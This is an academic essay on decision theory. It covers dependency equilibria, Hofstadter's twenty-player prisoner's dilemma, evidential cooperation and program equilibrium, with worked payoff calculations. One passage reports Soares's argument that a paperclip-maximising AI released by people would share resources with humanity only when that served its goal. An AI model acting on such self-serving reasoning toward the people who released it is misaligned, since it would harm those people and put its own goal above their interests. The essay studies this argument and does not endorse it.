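Hofstadter's argument is related to the mirror principle in philosophy, which says that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn agrees with its defenders' conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma but thinks they reach it too quickly. Like Hofstadter's argument, the principle doesn't rule out joint defection without a theory of rational choice. Spohn adds that the principle is hard to apply to asymmetric games, whereas his own concept doesn't depend on symmetry.

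Spohn and colleagues illustrate this last point with an ultimatum game. One player proposes either to split $4 equally or to keep $3 of it, and the other accepts or rejects. If he rejects, both get nothing. An accepted equal split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks he would reject the unequal split with probability at least 1/3. In the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, she proposes to keep $3 and he accepts.

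However, joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept by itself shows only that cooperation can be rational. Showing that players should cooperate requires a further rule, such as choosing an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for everyone. That rule is reasonable, but it plays much the same role as Hofstadter's instruction to pick the best uniform outcome. Spohn and colleagues leave open the general problem of choosing among equilibria, and acknowledge that it looks more pressing for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria.

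A typical game has many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the high-dimensional set that contains them with the game's Nash equilibria, which are isolated points. It studies intermediate concepts that allow dependence only between certain players. *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma*, an online post, proposes an alternative concept for players who cooperate because they believe they are similar, not because they predict each other. One of its examples has three equilibria, and the players use the same strategy in only one of them.

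Players who believe their choices are linked can still be in a dependency equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both may be certain that whatever one chooses, the other will choose the opposite. Each then expects to get nothing from either option, so neither has a reason to switch.

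### Where the dependence comes from

Spohn argues that when players choose simultaneously and can't communicate, the dependence between their actions may be a sign that the actions have a common cause. If the dependence were itself causal, it would be circular, since each action depends on the other. He relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. A person's beliefs and desires cause her actions, and two people may have shaped each other's beliefs and desires long before they have to choose. Spohn and colleagues use the example of the original two prisoners, who have committed many crimes together and needn't lose their mutual expectations when the police separate them. In work on learning agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) obtains Spohn's equilibria within a broader concept by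 giving the agents a shared correlating device.

A causal decision theorist may reply that someone deciding what to do should treat her choice as an intervention, cut off from its earlier causes, so a common cause can't link it to anyone else's choice. Spohn and colleagues answer that decision theory explains choices by the agent's beliefs and desires, so it can't treat choices as having no causes. The causal theorist can accept this and still defect, because the other player's state of mind is already fixed.

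I find the second reply hard to answer on causal grounds. Spohn writes that the players are free to maintain their "entanglement" and cooperate, or to break it and defect. But like Hofstadter's example of two counties that vote alike, the appeal to a common cause answers the charge of magical thinking but doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to cooperate. Spohn and colleagues say they needn't take sides between causal and evidential decision theory, although in their equilibrium each player follows the evidential rule.

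### When the players' estimates differ

A dependency equilibrium is a single distribution that both players believe. Spohn and colleagues prove that if the players all know a distribution, and know that everyone maximises conditional expected payoff, then that distribution must be a dependency equilibrium. They point out that a public announcement could give the players this knowledge. Without that knowledge, each player has only her own estimate of the distribution.

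They also consider players who adjust their beliefs step by step while deliberating. If a player's beliefs settle, they settle on a dependency equilibrium, but it is private to that player. Ann's beliefs may settle on joint cooperation and Bob's on joint defection, in which case Ann cooperates and gets 0 while Bob defects and gets 3. Both followed the same theory of choice, and each expected to be in an equilibrium. But an outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects is the only kind that can't be certain in any dependency equilibrium of the standard game.

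Repeated play wouldn't necessarily bring their estimates together, because experience tests only the estimate for the action a player takes. Ann would soon notice that Bob doesn't cooperate when she does. But two players who always defect learn only that each defects when the other does, not what would have happened if one had decided to cooperate. Each may put q_C at 0.4 and defect indefinitely, even if their reasoning is so similar that a change of mind in one would almost always accompany a change of mind in the other. Similarly, two players who always cooperate never test q_D, although their cooperation depends on a low value of it.

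Two people can therefore agree about everything either has ever done and still disagree about how strongly their choices are linked. The objection is that their estimates need not converge, because there may be no fact for the untested estimate to match. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's related concept of a consistent evidential equilibrium, which Spohn and colleagues discuss, has the same gap. It requires each player to be correct only about what the others do given the strategy she actually chooses, so her other estimates can be inaccurate.

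Deliberate experiments don't fully solve the problem. A player who usually defects could occasionally toss a coin and cooperate if it lands heads. But this would show her how the other player acts when a coin makes her cooperate, not how he acts when her own reasoning leads her to cooperate, which is what she wants to know. If the coin is private, the experiment breaks the link between their choices that she is trying to measure.

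Records of many similar pairs would be more useful. If some pairs cooperate, some defect and some do one of each, an observer can count how often cooperators meet cooperators and how often defectors meet defectors. Both frequencies are then facts, as they would be in a large population that played according to the table above. Players would still have to agree on which pairs resemble their own, and if nearly everyone in the population acts alike, there is little evidence for one of the two frequencies. Players could also compare how well their methods of judging similarity have predicted other people's choices, and adopt the more accurate one. This seems to me the best remedy for players who can talk beforehand, although it assumes that a method that worked on other cases will work on this one.

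Players who could read each other's programs would have more evidence, but they could still disagree if neither could work out what the other's program would do before choosing. A more general equilibrium concept doesn't remove the disagreement either. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents who cooperate without contact because their decisions are evidence about one another. It extends dependency equilibria to players with private information about their own situations, and proves that any outcome better for everyone than the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. But the players in these equilibria share a belief about how their actions are related, and Ann and Bob do not.

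## Who gains and who loses when only some cooperate

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator always gets S, the worst payoff in the game. With more players, cooperators also benefit one another, so a large enough group of them can do better than if everyone had defected, although the defectors do better still. Hofstadter's twenty-player game shows how large the group has to be, and when his friends played it, too few of them cooperated.

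### Hofstadter's test

Six of the twenty friends cooperated. Each cooperator collected $3 from each of the other five and nothing from the fourteen defectors, for a total of $15. Each defector collected $5 from each cooperator and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Hofstadter gives the same totals in his column.

Several defectors argued from dominance. David Policansky opened his phone call by asking for his $19, then said the letter amounted to a choice between two buttons, one of which paid more. Dorothy Denning said she would always do at least as well by defecting. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Others were less comfortable. Nagel had lost sleep over his decision, and Buresh, who had just defected himself, called the others rats when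 he heard that most of them had defected.

The cooperators' reasons had little in common. Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that he would enjoy $3 earned by cooperating more than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Dorothy Denning's husband Peter also cooperated, but the column doesn't include his reason. Hofstadter complained that people were cooperating for the wrong reasons. None of the three whose reasons he reports expected the others to make the same choice.

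We can therefore learn little from the result about players who share a decision procedure. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph telling his friends that they were all very rational and should disregard feelings such as guilt. That might have persuaded some defectors to cooperate, but it would also have undercut Dennett's reason for cooperating.

Similarity helped Hofstadter predict the result. Five of the first seven friends he mentions defected, and he asked whether one could project a final split of about 14 defectors to 6 cooperators, which was the exact result. With only seven replies to go on, that accuracy was at least partly luck. But his explanation, that people feel much the same conflicting pressures and weigh them somewhat differently, is plausible. Such a group can split in predictable proportions even if no member's choice reliably predicts another's.

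### How many cooperators it takes

If there are k cooperators in all, each of them gets 3(k − 1) dollars and each defector gets 19 + 4k dollars.

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $19 | $19.00 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 | $34.60 |
| 7 | $18 | $47 | $36.85 |
| 8 | $21 | $51 | $39.00 |
| 9 | $24 | $55 | $41.05 |
| 10 | $27 | $59 | $43.00 |
| 19 | $54 | $95 | $56.05 |
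| 20 | $57 | – | $57.00 |

Cooperators earn more than they would under universal defection only if at least eight players cooperate, and defectors earn more than they would under universal cooperation only if at least ten do. Six of Hofstadter's friends cooperated, so each cooperator got $4 less than if everyone had defected, and each defector got $14 less than if everyone had cooperated.

Hofstadter made the second comparison in a later column, where he argued that selfish choices damage the individual as well as the group. The comparison is correct, but a defector who switched alone would have been one of seven cooperators and received $18 instead of $43. If m of the fourteen defectors had switched together, each of them would have received 15 + 3m dollars, which is more than $43 only if m is at least ten. If exactly ten had switched, they would have received $45 each, and the four remaining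 defectors would have received $83 each.

If the six cooperators had all defected, they would have received $19 each instead of $15. So even if they had known that they would all decide alike and that everyone else would defect, they should have defected under Hofstadter's method of comparing uniform choices.

Each additional cooperator adds $3 to every other cooperator's payoff and $4 to every defector's. Peter Denning cooperated and his wife defected, so his choice gave her an extra $4, but it cost him $24. Together they received $58, and they would have received $78 if he had defected too. With k cooperators, a defector receives 22 + k dollars more than a cooperator, so the gap widens as more players cooperate.

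### Eight players who decide alike

Suppose that eight of the twenty players know they will all make the same choice, and that the other twelve will defect whatever happens. If the eight defect, everyone gets $19. If they cooperate, they get $21 each and the twelve get $51 each. The eight should cooperate, by the same reasoning that leads exact copies to cooperate, even though most of the players they face will defect.

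The eight cooperators gain very little from cooperating. Their cooperation adds $400 to the total payout, and $384 of that goes to the twelve outsiders. In one ordinary sense the eight are exploited, because the outsiders collect most of the benefit and bear none of the cost. But the outsiders take nothing that the eight would otherwise have had. If the eight defected in protest, each of them would lose $2 and each outsider would lose $32.

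A causal decision theorist would object that each of the eight gives up much more than that, because a player who defects while the other seven cooperate gets $47, not $21. Players who decide alike never reach that outcome, but decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should treat the others' choices as fixed. The eight are doing well for themselves only if the right comparison is between $21 and $19.

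Even by that standard, certain cooperation is not their best plan. If each of the eight independently cooperates with probability p, each expects

7(1 + 3p − p²) + 12(1 − p) = 19 + 9p − 7p².

The first term comes from the seven other members of the group, and the second from the twelve defectors. The total is greatest at p = 9/14, or about 0.64, where each member expects $21.89. If the members can draw lots, they do better by choosing five to cooperate and three to defect. The five cooperators get $12 each and the three defectors get $39 each, so each member expects $22.13 before the draw.

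| Plan for the eight | Each member expects | Each outsider expects |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | $19.00 | $19.00 |
| All cooperate | $21.00 | $51.00 |
| Each cooperates with probability 9/14 | $21.89 | $39.57 |
| Five chosen by lot cooperate | $22.13 | $39.00 |

Players can gain from randomising here because outsiders are present, whereas in the high-temptation game they gain because of the payoffs. Cooperating with someone who is sure to defect costs a player $1 and brings her nothing, so the group gains by cooperating somewhat less often. A group whose members randomise independently should cooperate with certainty only if it has at least eleven members. A group of six or seven is too small to gain from certain cooperation but can still gain a little by cooperating occasionally.

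How large a group must be to gain from cooperating depends heavily on the payoffs. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses a version of Hofstadter's game in which cooperating gives each of the other nineteen players $2 and defecting gives the defector $5. Four players who decide alike are enough, because each gives up $5 and receives $6 from the other three. The other sixteen players don't affect this comparison, because they contribute the same amount whether the four cooperate or defect.

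Oesterheld mainly discusses cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who can never meet. He supposes that 99.99 per cent of them are unaffected by arguments like Hofstadter's. If that leaves a billion others, and one agent's cooperation makes each of them 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. He concludes that it doesn't matter how many free riders she also helps. That is true of her decision whether to cooperate, but the free riders may still end up with more than she does.

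In some games, free riders gain nothing from other players' cooperation. Hofstadter imagined twenty people who each choose whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes it has a 1 in 10 chance of dying. If N people refrain, each of them has a 1 in N² chance of dying. If four people cooperate by refraining, each faces a risk of 1 in 16, which is lower than the 1 in 10 risk for those who push. If three or fewer refrain, they do worse than those who push, and a lone refrainer is certain to die.

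### Four sources of partial cooperation

When some players cooperate and others defect, the payoffs are the same whatever caused the split, but whether anyone has grounds for complaint depends on that cause.

| Source of the split | Equal expected payoffs? | Equal final payoffs? | Who has reason to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent randomising | Yes | Usually not | Nobody, if everyone obeyed the roll |
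| Assigned roles | Yes, before a fair draw | No | Cooperators, if the draw was unfair |
| Imperfect similarity | Only if errors are equally likely | Not if someone errs | Players who erred less often than others |
| Outsiders with another procedure | No | No | Cooperators, if the outsiders could have joined them |

If all twenty players toss coins to decide, their expected payoffs are equal. If exactly ten of them end up cooperating, the cooperators get $27 each and the defectors get $59 each. A player who gets $27 has no complaint against those who got $59, since they took the same gamble under the same rule. She can complain that the group chose a poor rule, because cooperating for certain would have given everyone $57, but every other player has that complaint too.

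A draw that assigns ten players to each role produces the same payoffs of $27 and $59. Assigning roles by name is different. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who proposes the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Everyone could follow this same rule, and it would give Dennis more than any rule under which he cooperates. But he proposes it because he is Dennis, and a player called Dana has the same kind of reason to propose an exception for herself. If the others reason as he does, he should expect them to exempt themselves, not him.

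This argument rules out exceptions that players invent for their own benefit. It still allows some uses of names, because exact copies can use numbers to coordinate when they would all gain from taking different actions. The difficulty arises when one role gets more than the other. Unless players take turns or have their roles reassigned at random, a player who knows her name knows from the start which payoff she will get.

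Players who are imperfectly similar can still have equal expected payoffs if their imperfections are symmetric. Suppose all twenty players decide to cooperate, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of defecting by mistake. Each expects about $56. If exactly one player slips, she gets $95 and the rest get $54. But a player who slips 10 per cent of the time while the others slip 5 per cent of the time expects about $1.85 more than if she were as careful as they are. The others may fairly complain about her, even if she never intends to defect, because she profits from her unreliability at their expense.

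Players can also estimate their similarity differently, as Ann and Bob did, and then they have no common expectation by which to judge the result. Ann can say that her estimate was wrong, but Bob didn't break a shared rule.

When only eight of the twenty players are in the cooperating group, anyone who knows who they are can predict before play that each of them will get $21 and each of the others $51. The eight have no complaint against one another, but they may have one against the twelve, depending on what the twelve could have done. If the twelve were also certain to decide alike, and knew that the eight would cooperate, they could each get $57 instead of $51 by cooperating too. By defecting, they would be missing that gain as well as free-riding. If the twelve decide independently, though, a player who joins the eight alone gets $24 instead of $51, so asking her to join means asking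 her to give up $27.

The inequality may matter in the long run. If payoffs determine how many successors each type of player has, cooperators who make up 40 per cent of the first generation would make up only about 22 per cent of the next. The online post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that theories which count such non-causal links between choices may recommend the act with the highest expected value without helping their followers acquire more resources than others. Hofstadter quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who similarly concluded that "Conscience is self-eliminating" when people are urged to have fewer children as a matter of conscience.

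### Judging before and after the roles are known

The post also distinguishes between strategies that are optimal ex ante, or best given the agent's uncertainty when she chooses, and those that are optimal ex post, or in fact better for her than the alternatives would have been. Drawing lots to choose five of the eight to cooperate is better ex ante than having all eight cooperate, because each expects $22.13 instead of $21. Ex post, the five who are picked to cooperate get $12 each, less than the $19 they would have had if everyone had defected.

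The case for judging before the draw is that each member had the same chance of losing and expected to gain from taking part. If losing were a good enough reason to withdraw, it would be a good enough reason for whichever five lost. No draw would then hold once its result was known, and the group would have to give up the gain. The five would have been happy to keep $39 if they had won, so they object to the result rather than the procedure.

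Oesterheld supports this view with a game called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses her $100. Oesterheld thinks she should pay anyway, because she would have committed to paying before she knew the result.

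Another of his examples shows that re-evaluating the options after each new piece of information can harm everyone. The players in his version of Hofstadter's game reply by postcard. A postal worker, who reads the cards and predicts almost perfectly, tells one player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her choice no longer gives her useful evidence about theirs, so she defects. The postal worker tells the other players his predictions too, and they defect as well. If all twenty defect, they get $5 each instead of the $38 each they would have got by cooperating. Even the news that everyone else had cooperated would have led each of them to defect. Players who settled on cooperating before the postal worker spoke, and kept to it, would have avoided this.

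The opposing argument is that players receive actual payoffs, not the average. The five who lost the draw have $12 each, and their expected payoff was $22.13 only while they didn't know the result. A player who judges by what she now knows isn't mistaken about her prospects. She can also question whether the chances were ever equal, because a lottery gives everyone a chance of each role, but a player whose role depends on her name or her place in a queue may never have had any chance of the other one.

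Oesterheld's "donation ladder" illustrates this difficulty. Players form a line. Cooperating gives the next player $5, and defecting gives the defector $2. Nobody stands before the first player, so nobody can give her $5. Twenty players who don't know their places each expect $4.75 if all cooperate and $2 if all defect, so they have reason to cooperate. But if all cooperate, the first player gets nothing, which is $2 less than she would get if all defected.

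If the players know their places, the first has no reason to cooperate. The second can work this out, so she expects nothing from the first and defects too. The same reasoning applies to each later player, so everyone defects and gets $2. Players who act on the plan they would have chosen before learning their places still cooperate. Oesterheld also suggests that a player far down the line might do better not to trace this reasoning back to the first player, since her neighbours are in nearly the same position and may stop thinking at the same point. This works only as long as her predecessor doesn't trace it back either.

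He grants that his case for ignoring such information rests on what a player would have committed to beforehand, and that justifications that don't appeal to commitment are more complicated and not well established. How far the first player in the ladder must accept her loss therefore depends on how she came to be first. If she joined the game before an actual draw for places, she took a good gamble and lost. If she has always been first, the person who might have stood elsewhere is imaginary, and she has a much better case for judging by her actual place.

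The eight and the twelve are even further from having shared a gamble, because the two groups make decisions differently. A player who didn't yet know her group would want the eight to all cooperate, since she would then expect $39 instead of $19. But to treat membership as the result of a lottery, she would have to choose a plan for people who don't choose by her method.

### Players whose choices do not depend on yours

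Functional decision theory tells exact copies to cooperate, but Soares, its co-author, argues that this does not make its followers generous to others. They have no basic preference for cooperating, and do so when it gets them more of what they want, which requires the other player's choice to depend in the right way on theirs. Such an agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock's move is the same whatever she does. Similarly, she takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where someone fills the closed box without predicting anything.

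Soares was responding to the hope that an AI that cared only about making paperclips would leave humanity a share of the universe out of fellowship between good reasoners. He replied that the AI would do so only if it got more paperclips that way. People could give it that reason only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would later leave them a share. If they can't tell an AI that would share from one that wouldn't, they will make the same decision in both cases, and the AI loses nothing by not sharing. Some of Soares's critics accept much of this reasoning but think that such an AI might still spend a tiny fraction of its resources on humans for other reasons.

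He allows an exception that depends on whom else the agent might meet. Suppose some opponents are rocks, which always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate with both them and a rock. In the standard game, an agent who cooperates with everyone gets 2 each time, while one who defects against everyone gets 3 from a rock and 1 from anyone else. Cooperating with rocks is therefore worthwhile if more than half of her opponents are of the second kind. The exception also requires those opponents to know how she would treat a rock, and they have no way to find out in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

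The argument has the awkward consequence that the eight players who decide alike will defect if enough of the twelve outsiders cooperate. If j outsiders cooperate regardless of what the eight do, each of the eight gets 21 + 3j dollars if they all cooperate and 19 + 4j dollars if they all defect. The two payoffs are equal when j is 2, and defecting pays more when j is higher. The eight therefore cooperate if the outsiders are all certain to defect. But if all twelve are certain to cooperate, the eight defect and get $67 each instead of $57, which leaves the outsiders with $33 each. The outsiders then have a complaint against the eight, even though the eight share a decision procedure and follow it perfectly.

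A player may have reason to help others who can't repay her, even though she has none to help those whose choices are unconnected with hers. In the donation ladder, no player can benefit the one just before her. She may still have reason to help the player after her, because the player before her faces a similar choice and will probably make it the same way. Oesterheld therefore warns against excluding people just because they can't reciprocate. A player who looks for such exclusions should expect similar players to do the same, and some of their exclusions will apply to her.

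He thinks one exclusion is safe, namely leaving out those who don't cooperate on the basis of similarity at all. Everyone who does cooperate on that basis knows that the exclusion won't affect her, so she has no reason to fear that others will adopt it. In practice the boundary is a matter of degree. Suppose that helping another player costs b and that her help would be worth B. An evidential decision theorist should help if

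B > b / (q_C − q_D),

where q_C and q_D are again the other player's chances of cooperating if she cooperates and if she defects. If each player is 80 per cent likely to match the other, the help has to be worth at least five thirds of what it costs. Less similar players qualify only for help that is cheaper relative to its value.

If the eight could cooperate with one another and defect against the twelve who always defect, they would get 7 × 3 + 12 × 1 = $33 each, compared with $21 from cooperating with everyone. The twelve would get $19 each. Hofstadter's rules prevent this by requiring each player to make the same move against every opponent. Even if players could choose a separate move for each opponent, the eight would need some way to recognise one another before choosing.

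## What program equilibrium allows

Players can recognise one another by writing down their decision procedures and letting each procedure read the others. In a program game, players simultaneously submit computer programs that choose actions for them in an ordinary game, called the base game. Each program receives the text of every program as input, often along with its own player number, and returns an action or a probability for each action. The players then get the payoffs of the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

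Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*. He used a simple programming language without loops, so that every program stops, and assumed that anyone who submits a faulty program gets a very bad payoff.

### The copy-matching program

The best-known program for the prisoner's dilemma has two instructions:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

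In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) credit this program to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz. The program never gets stuck in a loop, because it compares the text of the two players' programs without running either. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann, who explained that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

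Suppose both players submit this program in the standard game. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so two copies form a program equilibrium. The same proof works in every prisoner's dilemma, because R > P > S.

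Players can submit this program without accepting the premise missing from Hofstadter's argument. A player's choice of program affects what the other program does, because the other program reads hers. A causal decision theorist who expects her opponent to submit the copy-matching program will therefore submit it too. The programs themselves don't weigh payoffs. In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Oesterheld said they just do what their source code says. He thought the question of which program a person should submit was less philosophical than the question of what the program should do, and that the connection between the two was still unsettled.

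Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Because each defects whatever it reads, neither player can get more than her current payoff of 1 by submitting a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if a base game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

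Two players can submit identical programs, each expecting the other to do so, and either both cooperate or both defect. Neither always defecting nor copy-matching dominates the other. Against a copy-matching program, always defecting gets 1, while another copy gets 2. But against a program that cooperates with "always defect" and defects against everything else, always defecting gets 3 and copy-matching gets 1.

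### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any finite game. The construction starts with a target combination of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed. Every player submits the same program, which works as follows.

1. List the target strategy for each player number.
2. List, for each player, the strategies with which the others can hold that player's payoff down as far as possible.
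3. Compare every program with this one. If one differs, play this player's part in holding its owner down.
4. If all the programs match, play the target strategy for this player's number.

When everyone submits this program, the texts match and the programs play the target. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold her payoff down. She has no reason to switch as long as the target gives her at least as much as she would get by switching. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games.

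No program equilibrium gives a player less than her security level, because she can always submit a program that ignores the others and plays her safest strategy. In a two-player game, her opponent can prevent her from getting more than that level. Programs can therefore sustain a target if and only if it gives both players at least their security levels.

With three or more players, the payoff a player can guarantee herself can be lower than the lowest payoff her opponents can hold her to by randomising separately. In one example, a player goes left or right while two opponents each pick 0 or 1. She gets nothing if she goes left and both pick 0, or if she goes right and both pick 1, and otherwise she gets 1. She can guarantee herself an expected 1/2 by tossing a coin. If her opponents randomise separately, their best option is to toss a coin each, which gives her an expected 3/4 whichever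 way she goes. Tennenholtz's program punishes with separate randomising, so his theorem covers only targets that give her at least 3/4. The two payoffs are equal in prisoner's dilemmas of any size, because the worst the others can do to a player is defect, and her best reply is to defect too.

In the standard game, players who cooperate with independent probabilities p and q have expected payoffs of 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p. Both are at least 1 exactly when q ≥ p/2 and p ≥ q/2. Programs can therefore sustain any pair of probabilities in which each player cooperates at least half as often as the other. They can't sustain an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and could secure 1 with a program that always defects.

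They can come close, though. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The full-time cooperator expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the other player expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The full-time cooperator accepts this because her opponent's program would always defect if she submitted anything else, which would leave her with at most 1. In the most unequal case, the other player cooperates half the time, and the two expect 1 and 2.5. The players don't need a shared coin in either case, since only one of them randomises. They also need less trust than they would with a private die, because the full-time cooperator's program can read the probability in the other player's program.

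In the high-temptation game, a public coin that picks which player cooperates gives each player an expected payoff of 3, but this arrangement isn't a correlated equilibrium. Programs can sustain it if the players submit them before the coin lands. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, and she can't change her program after the coin picks her to cooperate.

Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this case, because his programs randomise independently. But the players can randomise jointly if each adds a line to her program containing a 0 or a 1, which the programs ignore when they compare texts. If the digits match, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. If they differ, the players swap roles. As long as one player chooses her digit with a fair coin toss, the two outcomes are equally likely whatever digit the other chooses.

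### Eight cooperators and twelve defectors

Programs can also sustain partial cooperation with no randomness at all. Suppose everyone in the twenty-player game submits this program:

- If all twenty programs are identical, cooperate if this player's number is 8 or lower, and defect if it is higher.
- If any program differs, defect.

The first eight players then cooperate and get $21 each, and the other twelve defect and get $51 each. If one player submits a different program, the other nineteen defect. She gets $19 if her program defects and nothing if it cooperates, so the most she can get is $19, which is also her security level. Both $21 and $51 are more than that, so nobody gains by switching, and the twenty identical programs form an equilibrium.

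The programs can take different roles because Tennenholtz's language includes a term, MY INDEX, that stands for the number of the player whose program is running.

Players without numbers could still divide the roles by submitting slightly different texts. Each program would include a line that reads either "cooperator" or "defector", and would act on that line only if the texts were otherwise identical and exactly eight had "cooperator". Otherwise it would defect. A cooperator who changed her line would leave only seven cooperators, so everyone would defect and she would get $19 instead of $21. A defector who changed hers would get $19 instead of $51.

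Programs can sustain any fixed group of eight or more cooperators, but not a group of one to seven, because even seven cooperators get only $18 each. There are 1,048,576 combinations of cooperation and defection for twenty players, and 910,597 of these, about 87 per cent, are the outcome of some program equilibrium.

One of them is Oesterheld's rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If all twenty players submit it as a copy-matching program, Dennis gets $95 and the others get $54 each. Anyone who refuses to submit it gets $19. If Dana submits a version that exempts her instead, the texts differ and all twenty players get $19. This is a reason to doubt that the players will settle on Dennis's rule, but the rule is still an equilibrium.

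### Which equilibrium the players reach

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching programs alone, but all of them might gain by switching together. If all twenty players in the example above switched to a program under which everyone cooperates, each would get $57, more than either the cooperators' $21 or the defectors' $51. Requiring efficiency therefore rules out this equilibrium, along with universal defection.

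Requiring efficiency doesn't rule out Dennis's rule, because every other outcome gives him less than $95. Requiring equal payoffs does rule it out, but permits universal defection. In the twenty-player game, only universal cooperation meets both requirements. In the high-temptation game, however, players who have a public coin and care about equal expected payoffs should use it to pick which one of them cooperates. Joint cooperation, worth 2 each, is the best they can do only if they insist on equal payoffs after the coin has landed.

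The definition of program equilibrium doesn't require the outcome to be efficient or fair. Oesterheld told Filan that he had mixed feelings about folk theorems because they show that programs can sustain a lot of very bad outcomes, though many game theorists regard the theorems as good news. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely players are to settle on the same one.

Players might settle on a program through evolution. Suppose members of a large population meet at random to play the standard game, and programs that earn more become more common. If a share x of the population uses the copy-matching program and the rest always defect, a copy-matcher earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x on average and a defector earns 1. Copy-matching therefore spreads from any starting share, however small.

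Duclaux and colleagues simulated the same process with eight other programs, one of which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Their payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. In some of the game's equilibria everyone cooperates, in some everyone defects, and in others the players choose their programs at random and only sometimes cooperate. In the only symmetric equilibrium of this last kind, both programs cooperate with probability 11/18.

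With the original eight programs, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. With a larger set of ten, 97.5 per cent did. The result for eight programs rests on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs are. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations with those programs reached full cooperation.

### Programs written independently

Two people who each write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself may still defect against each other, because they may word their programs differently. Oesterheld's examples are a program with an extra space in it and a program that reads "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Each cooperates with its own copies but defects against the ordinary version. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Agreeing on one is much harder for people who write complicated programs at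 different times without knowing of each other.

Selection can favour one version, but not necessarily the better one. If shares a and b of a population use two versions that differ by a space, their users earn 1 + a and 1 + b in the standard game. The version that is more common at the start therefore spreads. The same would be true of two versions with unequal roles, as long as each gave its users enough on average.

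Looser tests of an opponent's program text are risky. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which programs checked whether their opponents contained a particular word. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

A program could instead test its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent's program and copying its action. If both players did this, each program would run the other forever. In Oesterheld's solution, the program cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without running another, and every run above it copies that action, so both programs always cooperate.

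They are also in equilibrium. If a player in the standard game switches to a program that cooperates with probability q against this one, she expects

1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

When ε is less than 1/2, this is greatest at q = 1, where it equals 2, so she gains nothing. Extra spaces make no difference, because the program responds only to what its opponent does. The drawback is time, since the programs need about 1/ε nested runs on average.

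With three players, each run has to start two more, and the number of runs can grow without end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by feeding every run the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point. If the players have a public source of random numbers, programs of this kind can sustain everything that text-matching programs can. Without one, a player can defect rarely and at random, and the other players' separate simulations will give different results about whether she defected, so it is hard for those players to punish her together. Oesterheld said in the interview that nobody had yet fully worked out what simulating programs can sustain in that case.

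### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Players can rarely read each other's full source code, so Oesterheld and colleagues study players whose programs receive only a single number, which measures how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for instance, the players cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

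If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold by a small amount d. She now cooperates with probability 1 − 2d, because her threshold is lower and the programs are less alike. Her opponent cooperates with probability 1 − d. In the standard game, she gains 2d by defecting more often and loses 2d because her opponent also defects more often, so she has no reason to change. If each player's cooperation were worth 3 to the other instead of 2, she would lose d overall.

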